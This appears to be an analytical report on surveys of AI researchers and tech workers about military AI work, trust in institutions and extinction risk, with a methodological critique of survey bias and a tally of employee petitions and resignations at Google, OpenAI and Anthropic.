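| Organization | Studied in the US | Studied in China |
|---|---|---|
| US government | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| Chinese government | 0.14 | 1.30 |
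| US military | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| Chinese military | 0.27 | 1.01 |
| Microsoft | 1.38 | 1.90 |
| Tencent | 0.54 | 1.59 |

The China-educated group trusted Western technology companies more than the US-educated group did, and slightly more than they trusted Chinese ones. The gap in trust between Western and Chinese companies was 0.27 points for the China-educated group and 0.71 points for the US-educated group. Although the samples were small, the two groups almost certainly differed in their views of Chinese companies and the Chinese government.

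Neither US-educated nor China-educated researchers had much trust in the military of the country where they had studied. On a scale where 1 means "not too much trust", US-educated researchers gave the US military 0.92, and China-educated researchers gave the Chinese military 1.01.

The first of these figures also helps explain why US-based researchers trusted the US military much less than the American public did (0.73 versus 1.56). Foreign-educated researchers may account for some of the gap, but researchers who had studied in the United States were still about 0.6 points below the public. Only 17 researchers were in this second group, so the exact size of the remaining gap is uncertain.

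All these answers date from 2019. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 may have changed opinions most in Europe, where the researchers had been the least favourable to military work. The 2026 survey of nine countries by Jungherr and colleagues can't be used to check this, because its respondents were members of the public and it included no question about working on military projects.

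### Regional differences in risk estimates

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey (Grace et al.), researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates gave a median 10 percent chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, compared with 5 percent for those who had studied in North America or Europe. Because of rounding, a fairly small difference in opinion could produce this gap.

The Asian group also looks more hopeful on the question where respondents divided 100 percent among possible long-run outcomes. Its median for extremely good outcomes was 15 percent, against 10 percent in the North American group, and its median for moderately bad outcomes was 10 percent, against 15. Both groups gave extremely bad outcomes a median of 5 percent. The extinction question alone therefore doesn't show that researchers educated in Asia are more pessimistic.

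An average for Asia also can't show what researchers in China believe. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) reviews public statements and official documents rather than survey answers, and finds that an influential minority of Chinese scholars have expressed concern about existential risk. A Chinese standards committee has also told providers of generative AI to pay close attention to its potential long-term risks. Concern about such risks is therefore not limited to the West, but these sources don't show how common it is among Chinese researchers. Prominent scholars may not be typical, and people choose what to say in public partly according to what their government encourages.

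### Seniority

The evidence on seniority is much thinner. Zhang and colleagues collected citation data, but used them to study who had answered the survey rather than whether highly cited researchers held different views. They compared respondents with a random sample of 446 people who had not responded. Respondents had an average *h-index* of about 14, compared with about 20 for nonrespondents. A researcher with an h-index of 20 has published 20 papers with at least 20 citations each. A third of respondents were still studying for a doctorate, compared with a fifth of nonrespondents.

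Senior researchers were therefore less likely to answer. This gives some support to Margaret Mitchell's suspicion that the AI Impacts survey, which invites people from the same conferences, overrepresents junior researchers. Whether that distorts the results depends on how much senior and junior researchers disagree, which the citation data don't measure. If senior researchers object less to work on autonomous weapons, for example, the figure of 74 percent opposed is too high.

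Seniority can also mean job level within a company. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, said that senior employees were more concerned than junior ones about AI ending all human life, according to TechSpot (2026). He had worked at two frontier labs and could hear what colleagues thought, but this is one person's impression.

He could be right. Senior staff may learn about the abilities of unreleased models earlier, and some joined the field when it was small and attracted many people who already worried about advanced AI. But junior staff may be just as worried and less willing to say so in front of colleagues. An anonymous survey that recorded job level could help separate these explanations, if employees trusted it enough to answer honestly.

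### Academia and industry

In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, academics and industry researchers gave nearly identical answers on average about autonomous weapons (-1.31 and -1.29) and logistics (0.48 and 0.47). Industry researchers were somewhat more opposed to surveillance work (-0.54, compared with -0.19 for academics). Some respondents worked in both sectors and counted in both groups, which would tend to make the groups look more alike.

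Industry researchers gave the US military an average trust rating of 1.00, and academics gave it 0.54. The industry figure comes from only 19 people, so the gap could be partly due to chance. Greater trust in the military did not go along with greater support for autonomous weapons work.

Researchers in academia and industry also gave similar answers on catastrophic risk. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, both groups gave a median probability of 5 percent for extinction or disempowerment, although industry researchers put slightly more weight on good outcomes. Karanam reports that in the University College London survey, about 3 percent of respondents in each sector named existential risk as their main worry. The two sectors may still differ in how often they named other worries, such as jobs or misinformation.

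Frontier labs may be an exception. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a "schism" between Silicon Valley and academia, based on interviews with leading researchers. All the interviewees from frontier companies were actively thinking about AI that automates AI research, and said their companies regularly discussed how such systems might improve themselves. One said management encouraged these conversations. Academics described a more sceptical culture, shaped by decades of unkept promises about AI and by a peer review system that rewards criticism.

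Interviewees at frontier companies attributed the divide to their first-hand experience of rapid progress. Some sceptics replied that these companies answer to investors rather than reviewers, and so have a reason to exaggerate. Both explanations could be true.

This divide is consistent with the agreement in the larger surveys. "Industry" in those surveys covers researchers at all kinds of companies, and frontier lab staff may be too few to affect the median. The interviews also concerned a particular scenario and how seriously people's workplaces took it. Someone who thinks AI will soon automate research may expect this to go well, and so wouldn't necessarily give a high estimate of extinction risk.

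### Experience with the Department of Defense

Aiken and colleagues found that respondents tended to be more positive about working on DoD projects if they had experience of DoD-funded work, were familiar with DoD or trusted the US government. The link with experience was stronger among people who had worked on such projects directly, and the link with familiarity was clearest among those who knew of specific AI projects.

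Aiken and colleagues found no significant differences between the East and West Coasts, between companies with more and fewer than 10,000 employees, or by political interest, citizenship or main job activity. Consultants and people whose jobs did not involve AI research or development may have been more positive. US citizens were slightly more likely to be positive, while noncitizens tended to be neutral, but there were too few noncitizens to be sure.

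Only 140 people answered the main question, so the lack of a significant difference between the coasts is weak evidence that none exists. A sample this small could easily miss a difference of ten percentage points in the share of positive respondents. The result still counts against the idea that San Francisco's workforce rejects military work while Washington's and Boston's embrace it. RAND also found more similarities than differences among its three groups of engineers.

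Respondents whose employers had DoD contracts did not differ detectably in their attitudes from other respondents, although respondents who reported experience of DoD-funded work had more positive views. Aiken and colleagues checked employers against federal contract records. Of the 62 companies, 47 percent had held a DoD contract since 2015, and these companies employed 63 percent of respondents.

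The likely reason is that many people don't know about their employer's contracts or don't work on them. Just over half of respondents said they had ever worked for an organization with DoD-funded work, and in 56 percent of those cases it was a past job. Only about a quarter of respondents therefore seem to have been describing their current employer, even though nearly two-thirds worked for a company with a recent contract. Some of those contracts may have ended before the respondent arrived. But a company with tens of thousands of employees can also sell DoD cloud storage or office software without most of its engineers noticing. Grouping respondents by their employer's contract records puts engineers who improve shopping recommendations in the same category as colleagues who build software for the Navy.

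Self-reports, by contrast, identify people who noticed the work or took part in it. Aiken and colleagues suggest that these are the people whose opinions such work is likely to shape. Opinions could also influence the self-reports, if people who like the military take more interest in whether their company works for it.

### Does experience change people's views?

Some respondents had avoided certain employers or projects because of worries about DoD, so those with experience of DoD work would be more positive on average even if the work never changed anyone's mind.

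People who disliked DoD work also cared more about who funded a project. Aiken and colleagues asked how important the funding source was in deciding whether to work on a project. Respondents who felt negative about DoD work gave an average of 4.4, roughly "very important", while those who felt positive gave 3.5, closer to "moderately important". Among respondents who considered the source important, 54 percent said the funder's mission had the greatest effect on their preferences.

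Aiken and colleagues also used contract records to compare staff at companies with and without DoD contracts, and found no difference in how warmly they felt toward DoD. If people with objections mostly avoided whole companies, staff at companies with contracts should have been warmer, even those who never worked on a military project. The sorting may happen mainly within companies, as people volunteer for some projects and avoid others, or job applicants may not know which companies have contracts. The sample may also have been too small to show a difference that exists.

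Experience may still have a real effect. Someone who expects to build weapons and ends up predicting equipment failures may come away with a better opinion of DoD, and so may someone who meets officers who take safety seriously. People may also get used to the work, as Abhishek Gupta suggested. But some people must have had bad experiences and left, which would make those who remain look more satisfied than the full group who tried the work.

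To separate these explanations, researchers would have to survey the same people before and after they worked on a military project. Staff assigned to the project would be more informative than volunteers because they did not choose the work. Aiken and colleagues surveyed people only once, so their results show who is more positive but not why. DoD therefore can't assume that reluctant engineers would become more positive about military work after trying one of its projects.

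### National security professionals

National security professionals are a useful comparison because they have plenty of experience with the military. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 of them for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Eighty-seven percent were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. About 45 of the 111 had worked at the Department of Defense.

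Despite this background, most wanted firm limits on military AI. Ninety-six percent said that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, 70 percent supported a ban on autonomous military action, and 56 percent supported a ban on lethal autonomy without human authorization. Lethal autonomy is one form of autonomous military action, so the last ban should have had at least as much support as the broader one. The wording probably affected the answers.

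The 56 percent of national security professionals who supported a ban is a smaller share than the 74 percent of ML researchers who opposed work on autonomous weapons in 2019, and the 79 percent of Americans who said in 2026 that a human should always make the final decision on lethal force. National security professionals may be more permissive than either group, but the figures measure different things (support for a ban, opposition to research, and agreement with a general principle), and the surveys of researchers and professionals took place seven years apart.

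The professionals' risk estimates also varied greatly by outcome. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 percent, with the middle half of answers ranging from 15 to 75 percent. But a majority put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years below 1 percent. Most of them apparently think people could lose control of an AI system without coming close to extinction. Twenty-six percent saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050.

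That extinction estimate is lower than the 5 percent median that ML researchers gave in 2023. But the researchers were asked about the next 100 years, twice the period in the professionals' question, and their question also included permanent disempowerment. The professionals' lower estimate may reflect either less worry about extinction or the narrower question.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. Of the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions, 61 percent put the risk of catastrophe at or above their own limit. These 56 were only half the sample, partly because many respondents felt too uncertain to name a limit.

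These respondents do not represent the national security community as a whole. IST recruited them through professional networks and participants' suggestions, and 93 percent had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute supported the project. The institute has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. A larger sample reduces only chance error, although the foreword presents the sample size as a safeguard against bias.

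Even so, the survey is a reason not to read too much into the link between experience and more favorable views in the CSET results. Many people who have spent years in government, including at DoD, still want to restrict what military AI may do. An engineer who comes to enjoy working with DoD could likewise still oppose autonomous weapons.

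## How surveys of AI workers can mislead

Most people invited to take a survey about AI don't respond. Aiken and colleagues received answers from about 4 percent of the AI professionals they invited, and RAND from 1.1 percent of the software engineers it invited. Even AI Impacts, which paid its respondents, received answers from only 15 percent of the researchers it contacted in 2023. If the people who didn't respond think differently from those who did, the results are wrong, and collecting more responses in the same way will not correct them.

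### Nonresponse bias

The size of this error depends on the response rate, *r*, and on how far apart the two groups are:

bias = (1 − *r*) × (respondents' average − nonrespondents' average)

In the survey by Aiken and colleagues, *r* was 0.04, and 24 percent of respondents felt negative about working on DoD projects. Nobody knows how the other 96 percent of those invited felt, so the same survey result could occur with very different true figures for everyone invited. If 40 percent of the nonrespondents felt negative, the bias would be 0.96 × (24 − 40), or about −15 percentage points, and the true figure would be about 39 percent. If only 15 percent of the nonrespondents felt negative, the true figure would be about 15 percent.

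A higher response rate may reduce the bias only slightly. Zhang and colleagues got answers from 17 percent of the ML researchers they contacted, so the share of nonrespondents in the formula is 0.83 for their survey instead of 0.96. With the same 16-point difference between respondents and nonrespondents, the bias would be 13 points instead of 15. The size of that difference matters far more, and knowing the response rate isn't enough to estimate it.

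### Does a low response rate mean a large bias?

A low response rate often doesn't bias a survey's results. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, cite a 2008 compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between nonresponse rates and bias. Miller and Aharoni (2015), in *Understanding Low Survey Response Rates Among Young U.S. Military Personnel*, point out that nobody has established a scientific threshold for an acceptable response rate.

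Nonresponse bias can be small on one question and large on another in the same poll. *What Low Response Rates Mean for Telephone Surveys*, by Keeter, Hatley and colleagues, compared Pew Research Center's telephone polls, which had response rates of about 9 percent, with government-funded surveys that had rates of 60 percent or more.

| Measure (US adults) | Telephone polls | High-response surveys |
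|---|---|---|
| Democrats' lead over Republicans, 2016 | 7 points | 9 points |
| No religious affiliation, 2016 | 23% | 22% |
| Registered to vote, 2014 | 70% | 63% |
| Contacted a public official in the past year | 25% | 10% |
| Worked with neighbors to solve a problem | 46% | 8% |

The telephone polls were accurate on party and religion but greatly exaggerated how active Americans are in their communities, probably because answering a survey is a small favor to a stranger, and people who volunteer and join things are more likely to do it. Keeter and colleagues also found that civic activity is not strongly related to most political attitudes, which is why the error did not affect the other questions.

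Surveys of AI workers ask about both attitudes and activism. Of all the researchers Zhang and colleagues asked about autonomous weapons, 74 percent opposed working on them and 45 percent said they would sign a petition if their organization took on such work. If people who answer surveys are also more willing to sign petitions, the 45 percent figure is too high even if the 74 percent figure is accurate.

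The respondents to the survey by Aiken and colleagues look unusually politically active. Seventy-one percent were very interested in government and politics, and 35 percent had donated to a political campaign in the past year. Aiken and colleagues attribute this to AI professionals' higher levels of education and income, which is plausible, but the sample would look the same if politically active people had been more willing to respond.

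Pew's reassuring results may not carry over to AI workers, who are a small and unusual group. Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues also report a clear counterexample in *Selection in Surveys*. They linked a labor market survey to administrative records for the full population, which gave them outcomes for people who had not answered. Participants and nonparticipants had very different outcomes, and the difference persisted after the researchers corrected for observable characteristics. Someone with only the survey answers could not have noticed it. So although Aiken and colleagues' respondents matched the people they invited in location and employer size, that is weak evidence that the two groups had similar opinions.

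### What the invitation test could detect

When Aiken and colleagues removed "defense" and "security" from some invitations, the response rate rose slightly but stayed between 3 and 4 percent. Each pilot round went to 300 people, so each version of the invitation drew at most about ten responses. A test this small would probably have missed the effect even if removing the military references had raised the response rate by half.

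The test is evidence against a very large effect, in which many critics delete the message as soon as they see the word "defense". But it doesn't cover people who accepted the neutral invitation, then closed the survey when they found questions about the Pentagon. Aiken and colleagues report a relatively high opt-out rate.

### Two response rates for one survey

The 2020 report by Aiken and colleagues gives 160 responses and a response rate of 4 percent, which fits the roughly 4,000 invitations it mentions. CSET's later summary of the same survey gives 164 responses and a rate of 1.4 percent, which would require about 11,700 invitations. CSET does not explain the change, and the summary's footnote on sampling refers readers to the 2020 report.

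Counting responses more strictly doesn't resolve the conflict. The 4 percent rate includes people who answered only some of the questions, and without them it is 3 percent. A rate of 1.4 percent from 4,000 invitations would mean 56 responses, fewer than the 67 or so people who completed the long version. The later figure may be based on invitations that the report left out, or it may be a mistake.

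The 2020 figures are better to cite because the report includes the number of invitations and the calculation method. The choice makes almost no difference to the possible bias. If 40 percent of nonrespondents felt negative about DoD work, the true figure would be 39.4 percent at the higher response rate and 39.8 percent at the lower.

### Small groups and margins of error

Chance adds a separate error, which depends on how many people answered a question. For a share *p* among *n* randomly chosen people, the usual 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The table gives this margin for some of the most quoted results. The RAND calculation uses the total number of respondents, on the assumption that all of them answered the question.

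| Result | Share | People | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncomfortable with unsupervised lethal force (RAND) | 71% | 1,178 | ±3 |
| Oppose work on autonomous weapons (Zhang and colleagues) | 74% | 306 | ±5 |
| Positive about DoD work (Aiken and colleagues) | 38% | 140 | ±8 |
| Willing to do the US humanitarian contract (Aiken and colleagues) | 86% | 21 | ±15 |
| Willing to do the US battlefield contract (Aiken and colleagues) | 42% | 19 | ±22 |

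The true share willing to work on the battlefield contract could therefore be anywhere from 20 to 64 percent. A writer who reports that "42 percent of AI professionals" would do such work is relying on eight people's answers.

The comparison between contracts is more reliable. The gap between the two US contracts is 44 points, with a margin of error of about 27 points, so the real gap is probably between 17 and 71 points. The experiment is good evidence that the type of project matters, but its estimate of the size of the effect is imprecise.

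The formula is unreliable when a group is small and the share is close to 0 or 100 percent. Three of the 33 people who felt negative about DoD work said a growing foreign threat would make them more willing. The formula gives 9 percent, plus or minus 10, which includes shares below zero. The Wilson interval, which suits small groups better, gives 3 to 24 percent.

A narrow margin of error can give false confidence because it accounts only for chance. RAND must have invited about 107,000 people to get 1,178 responses. If 55 percent of those who didn't answer were uncomfortable with unsupervised lethal force, the true figure would be about 55 percent, far outside the three-point margin around the survey's 71 percent. Inviting another 107,000 people in the same way would have narrowed the margin without reducing the bias.

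### People who are not on the list

Some people are missing from a survey because they were never invited. Aiken and colleagues' LinkedIn sample left out engineers who had no profile or whose email address the researchers could not find. They recognized that some companies might discourage staff from having profiles, though they knew of none that did. People who guard their privacy, or whose work is secret, may reveal little online, and their opinions on military and surveillance projects could well be unusual. The researchers also considered adding Austin, Chicago and St. Louis to the sample but decided against it.

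Lists of conference authors include doctoral students who have never worked for a company and leave out engineers who build AI products but don't publish. Staff at the frontier labs may also be missing because their employers keep their research secret.

Zhang and colleagues used a list made up mostly of people with papers accepted at the 2018 conferences, but it also included 2015 authors who had taken part in a 2016 survey of AI researchers. Because this second group had already answered one such survey, including them may have raised the 17 percent response rate without making the sample more representative.

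Event attendee lists are the narrowest source of survey respondents. The organizers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, for example, polled only people who had chosen to attend.

Pollsters can correct some of these problems in surveys of the general public. If a sample contains too few young men, for example, they use census figures to give more weight to the answers of the young men who responded. There is no comparable census of AI workers. Pew Research Center states that its survey of US AI experts represents only the experts who responded, since no definitive source describes the makeup of the whole group.

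### Why respondents might not answer frankly

Respondents may also shade their answers to make themselves look better, which researchers call *social desirability bias*. For example, Keeter and colleagues note that some people exaggerate how often they vote, and that they are more likely to do so when an interviewer is present. The main surveys of AI workers had no interviewer, which should reduce this bias.

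Some results still seem to flatter the respondents. Most of the AI professionals Aiken and colleagues surveyed agreed that social impact is a major factor in their choice of projects, and nearly all said they regularly think about the consequences of their work. Yet fewer than a third usually knew who was funding that work. Finding out who funds a product is a fairly obvious first step in considering its effects, though an engineer can think hard about them without knowing.

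It is hard to say which way the bias runs on questions about military work. An engineer whose teammates signed the petition against Project Maven may feel that the respectable answer is to refuse such work, while one at a defense contractor may feel the opposite. The two effects could cancel out in an overall average and still exaggerate the differences between employers.

Fear of being identified adds to the pressure. Aiken and colleagues chose people by name and employer and emailed them, so a cautious recipient had reason to wonder who could connect the answers to them. RAND's respondents had more reason to wonder, because their survey collected personal information and displayed a privacy statement immediately before the first question. According to the request for approval from the Department of Defense, RAND would destroy this information after writing its final report. The request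 also described the survey as containing no sensitive questions, but an engineer at a defense contractor might have considered it sensitive to criticize lethal AI in a DoD-funded survey.

Confidentiality agreements could have a similar effect. An agreement that protects trade secrets doesn't normally stop employees from giving an opinion about war, but few people will check with a lawyer before filling in a questionnaire. Employees on classified projects may also be unable to say they have worked for DoD, which would make such experience look rarer than it is. The few people who told Aiken and colleagues why they had declined the survey did not specifically mention confidentiality, though some said they did not feel comfortable taking part.

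A survey's sponsor can influence both who responds and what they say. People who distrust the Pentagon might ignore a survey it pays for, or they might answer it in order to complain. In their pilots, Aiken and colleagues named either Georgetown University or CSET as the sponsor, and described the research as about either national security or the AI workforce. This is a good way to test for sponsor effects, but the pilots got too few answers to show whether the sponsor's name changed anyone's opinion.

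Questions about hypothetical projects can also mislead. The contracts in the CSET experiment had no pay, deadline or manager waiting for an answer, so two people who read the same description of soldiers' headsets may have imagined quite different jobs. Researchers can reduce this problem by adding details or asking about decisions people have actually made.

### How a list experiment works

Researchers usually use a *list experiment* to estimate how many people would admit to something sensitive without learning what any one person has done. For example, they could estimate how many engineers have deliberately worked slowly on a military project because they objected to it.

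1. They randomly divide the respondents into two groups.
2. They show the first group four harmless statements, such as "I manage other people", "I have changed employer in the past two years", "I work from home on most days" and "I speak more than one language at work".
3. They show the second group the same four statements and a fifth: "I have deliberately worked slowly on a military project because I objected to it".
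4. They ask everyone *how many* of the statements are true of them, but not which ones.
5. They subtract the first group's average from the second group's.

If the averages are 1.8 and 2.0, the difference of 0.2 means that about 20 percent of engineers have worked slowly for this reason. The subtraction works because random assignment makes the harmless statements true about equally often in both groups, so the fifth statement is the only systematic difference. An engineer who answers "three" doesn't reveal which three statements are true.

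The protection fails for anyone who would have to answer "five", because that number reveals that every statement is true of them, including the sensitive one. Researchers therefore choose harmless statements that are rarely all true of the same person. The method also assumes that the sensitive statement doesn't change how people count the others. Someone alarmed by it may report a low number to be safe, which would make the estimate too low.

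The greatest drawback is lost precision, because the harmless statements add a lot of random variation that the subtraction does not remove. If people's counts typically vary by about one statement, a list experiment with 1,000 respondents has a margin of about 12 points, compared with 2.5 points for a direct question. With 160 respondents, as in the CSET survey, the margin would be about 31 points, which makes an estimate of 20 percent useless. A margin of five points would take about 6,100 respondents, or more than 150,000 invitations at a response rate of 4 percent. A list experiment also does not address nonresponse, since it can only make the people who answer more candid.

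### Better designs

Researchers can detect nonresponse bias by randomly varying the invitation. Suppose they invite 1,000 engineers without payment and offer another 1,000 $100 each. In the unpaid group, 50 people answer, and 12 of them (24 percent) feel negative about military work. In the paid group, 150 answer, and 45 (30 percent) feel negative. Since the groups were alike at the start, the payment brought in about 100 extra people, of whom about 33 felt negative. The people who answered only when paid were more negative than those who answered for free, which suggests that an unpaid survey understates opposition.

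This reasoning works only if the money attracts people without driving others away or changing anyone's answers, and if different people get different offers. Zhang and colleagues entered every respondent in the same prize draw, so their survey can't show what a better or worse offer would have done.

*A Survey Selection Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (Harris, Eckhardt and Goldfarb, 2024) proposes a cheaper method that relies on reminders. It compares people who answer early with people who answer late, and uses the difference to estimate the views of those who never answer. In a test on a survey of students at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, 37.4 percent of men who answered early and 36.3 percent of men who answered late planned a career in entrepreneurship, compared with 16.7 and 17.9 percent of women. The correction reduced the estimated gap between men and women from 21 percentage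 points to 19. Researchers who recorded how many requests each person received before answering could apply the method to an existing survey of AI workers at almost no cost.

In a survey by Dutz and colleagues, payments and reminder emails changed the mix of participants in opposite directions. People who respond to a reminder may therefore be quite unlike those who respond to money, and neither group necessarily resembles people who never respond. The researchers tried several existing methods of correcting for nonresponse, which gave ranges too wide to be useful or estimates far from the truth. They recommend building random payments into a survey from the start.

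With a panel, in which the same people answer repeatedly, researchers could see whether engineers changed their minds after an event such as the invasion of Ukraine, instead of comparing different people at different times. They would also know the earlier opinions of anyone who dropped out.

But a panel's response rate can be misleadingly high. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* for its 2024 survey of public attitudes to AI reports that 5,410 of 5,961 panel members answered, or 91 percent. The rate was 3 percent after accounting for people who had declined to join the panel or had since left it.

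Researchers could also take a random sample of employers and then a random sample of staff at each one. Aiken and colleagues had 160 respondents from 62 companies, an average of fewer than three per company, so they could not compare employers. Surveying more people at each company would allow such comparisons, but it would measure opinion across the industry less efficiently, because coworkers tend to think alike. Most respondents in the Aiken survey said their coworkers generally agreed about the implications of their work.

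Statisticians estimate this loss by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of respondents per company and *ρ* measures how similar colleagues' answers are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers' answers) to 1 (identical). If a survey has 50 respondents at each of 20 companies and an assumed *ρ* of 0.05, its 1,000 answers contain about as much information as 290 from unconnected people. A survey meant to describe the whole industry should therefore include many companies and only a few people from each.

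If companies supplied complete staff lists, researchers could reach employees who have no LinkedIn profile and publish no papers. They could also check whether junior staff or particular departments had not responded. But employees may not speak freely in a survey that their employer helped to arrange. An outside institute could help reassure them by collecting the answers itself, publishing results only for large groups and never giving the company individual responses.

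## What workers did: petitions, open letters and resignations

Petitions and resignations are a second kind of evidence about what technology workers think. Unlike survey respondents, who only describe their views, people who sign a letter act on them, often where colleagues and managers can see. But a count of signatures means little without the size of the workforce, which news reports often leave out.

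### Letters about military work

More than 3,000 employees signed the 2018 petition against Google's part in Project Maven. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 85,000 employees at the time, so roughly 3.5 percent signed. About a dozen people resigned, or one in 7,000.

During the Anthropic dispute, the letter "We Will Not Be Divided" asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to hold to Anthropic's two limits, on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures on 27 February. A day later, 573 current Google employees and 93 current OpenAI employees had signed, according to *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). Nolan put the total at nearly 900 on 10 March, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* put it at nearly 1,000.

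Alphabet then employed nearly 200,000 people, and OpenAI employed an estimated 10,000 at most. The 28 February signers made up about 0.3 percent of Alphabet's workforce and at least 0.9 percent of OpenAI's. Google staff provided 86 percent of the signatures, but OpenAI staff were about three times as likely to sign.

That comparison depends on who counts as a possible signer. Most Alphabet employees don't build AI models. If all 573 signers had worked at Google DeepMind, which has about 10,000 people, between 5 and 6 percent of its staff would have signed, a far higher rate than OpenAI's. Some probably worked elsewhere in Google, which would make DeepMind's rate lower.

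The letter's organisers checked that signers were current employees but let them withhold their names from the public. About half had done so when the letter had just over 450 signatures, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's two limits, so the first OpenAI staff to sign the petition were asking the company to keep its word. Within days it made its own deal with the Pentagon, and any staff who signed after that were criticising a decision that management had already made. A forum post from early March, *What will OpenAI employees do now who have signed notdividedorg petition*, counted 98 signers from OpenAI, only five more than on 28 February. Signing may have come to seem riskier, most people who cared may have already signed, or the rest may no longer have seen the point.

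More than 100 Google AI employees wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to ask for the same limits, according to The Decoder. Dean had already expressed support for Anthropic's position, so complaining to him was probably fairly safe. In March, Dean and more than 30 other Google and OpenAI employees filed a brief in support of Anthropic's lawsuit, Nolan reported. The brief made their names public, but it opposed the government, not their employers.

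In April, Google staff wrote to Sundar Pichai about the company's own Pentagon contract. They asked him to refuse all classified military work for the time being, because nobody outside the military could check how the military used the models. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported more than 600 signatories on 27 April, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents. A week later, after news that the contract had been signed, a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that about 1,000 people had signed the letter. If that is right, some 400 people signed after AFP's count, when the letter had little chance of stopping the deal.

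A thousand signers are about 0.5 percent of Alphabet's workforce, a seventh of the share that signed the Maven petition. Opposition to military work at Google may not have fallen by the same proportion. A former employee who left over Maven told Nolan that Google had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which staff had used to organise. Alphabet has also more than doubled in size, and many of the people it has added may have no connection with AI.

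The signatures on the two 2026 letters can't be added together, because both letters circulated at Google within ten weeks and many people could have signed both.

### Resignations over military work

At least four people have publicly left Google over its military contracts since the Pentagon deal. A director resigned in June (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, resigned in July after urging the company for months to adopt stronger restrictions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*). Two more DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, resigned in October. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) quotes a BBC report in which others said they were in the process of leaving.

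Four resignations in a workforce of nearly 200,000 is one in 50,000, a much lower rate than over Maven. The three from DeepMind are about one in 3,400 of its staff, a higher rate than for Google as a whole over Maven. Both figures count only people who publicly explained why they left, so they are incomplete. One DeepMind employee told the BBC that "a lot of people" with strong feelings about the company's ethics had left.

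An early count can also be too low because people take time to leave. Liguori worked on non-military software for routing electricity more efficiently. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she stopped work the day after Google announced the Pentagon contract in April, using sick leave and holiday. She resigned six months later. In 2018, by contrast, Google announced within months that it would let the Maven contract lapse, which gave anyone still thinking of leaving over it less reason to go.

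Some people give both military and broader reasons. Liguori objected to Google's work for Israel and the United States, and had also stopped believing that general-purpose AI would do more good than harm. Kirsch could be counted under either military work or AI risk, having doubted both that Google's oversight was good enough for classified military work and that the company could develop superintelligence safely.

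The OpenAI deal led at least one senior employee to resign from that company, according to Nolan.

### Letters about AI risk

Thirteen current and former employees of frontier AI labs signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a letter dated 4 June 2024. They asked AI companies to stop using confidentiality agreements to prevent criticism over risks, and to stop threatening critics' vested pay. They also asked for a verifiably anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They wanted staff to be free to raise their concerns publicly where no such process existed.

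Eleven of the 13 signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI. Six signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees. OpenAI had more than 1,000 employees at the time, so those four made up less than 0.4 percent of its staff. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company to sign by name.

A participation rate for the whole letter is hard to calculate because nobody knows how many former employees the organisers could have asked. Most of the named signers had already left, so they had less to lose than the anonymous ones. One named signer, Saunders (2024), told a US Senate committee that he had resigned from OpenAI because he "lost faith" that AI companies would make responsible decisions about artificial general intelligence on their own.

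"Pacing the Frontier" was published on 28 July 2026. Its signers asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to control how fast AI research is automated. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported that the letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day. A copy of the public list saved that evening by akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) shows the same total: 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and 18 from elsewhere. Of these, 867 gave their names and 267 did not.

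By 2 August the letter's site showed 1,324 signatures, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). About 86 percent were already there on the first day, which suggests the organisers had collected most of them privately before publication. If so, the list partly reflects whom the organisers knew and approached. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought the organisers had concentrated on senior staff.

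The same post quotes participation rates that Andrew Trask calculated on the day of publication by dividing the number of signatures from each company by the number of people listed on LinkedIn as working there. The rates were 9.8 percent for Anthropic (546 of 5,567), 3.3 percent for OpenAI (350 of 10,473) and 1.9 percent for Google DeepMind (199 of 10,219).

These rates are useful but rough. LinkedIn counts miss employees without a profile and include people who have left but not updated theirs. Trask counted signatures by searching the web page for each company's name, which would also count mentions in signers' comments. This may partly explain why Trask's figures are slightly higher than those in akrolsmir's copy.

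The rate for Google is more seriously flawed because Trask divided the number of signers from all of Google by the number of staff at DeepMind alone. The signers include people from other divisions, such as a security officer at Google Cloud. DeepMind's own rate must therefore be below 1.9 percent, and the rate for Alphabet as a whole is about 0.1 percent.

The table compares the letters, using akrolsmir's first-day numbers for "Pacing the Frontier". For Google's signers it gives the share of Alphabet's whole workforce.

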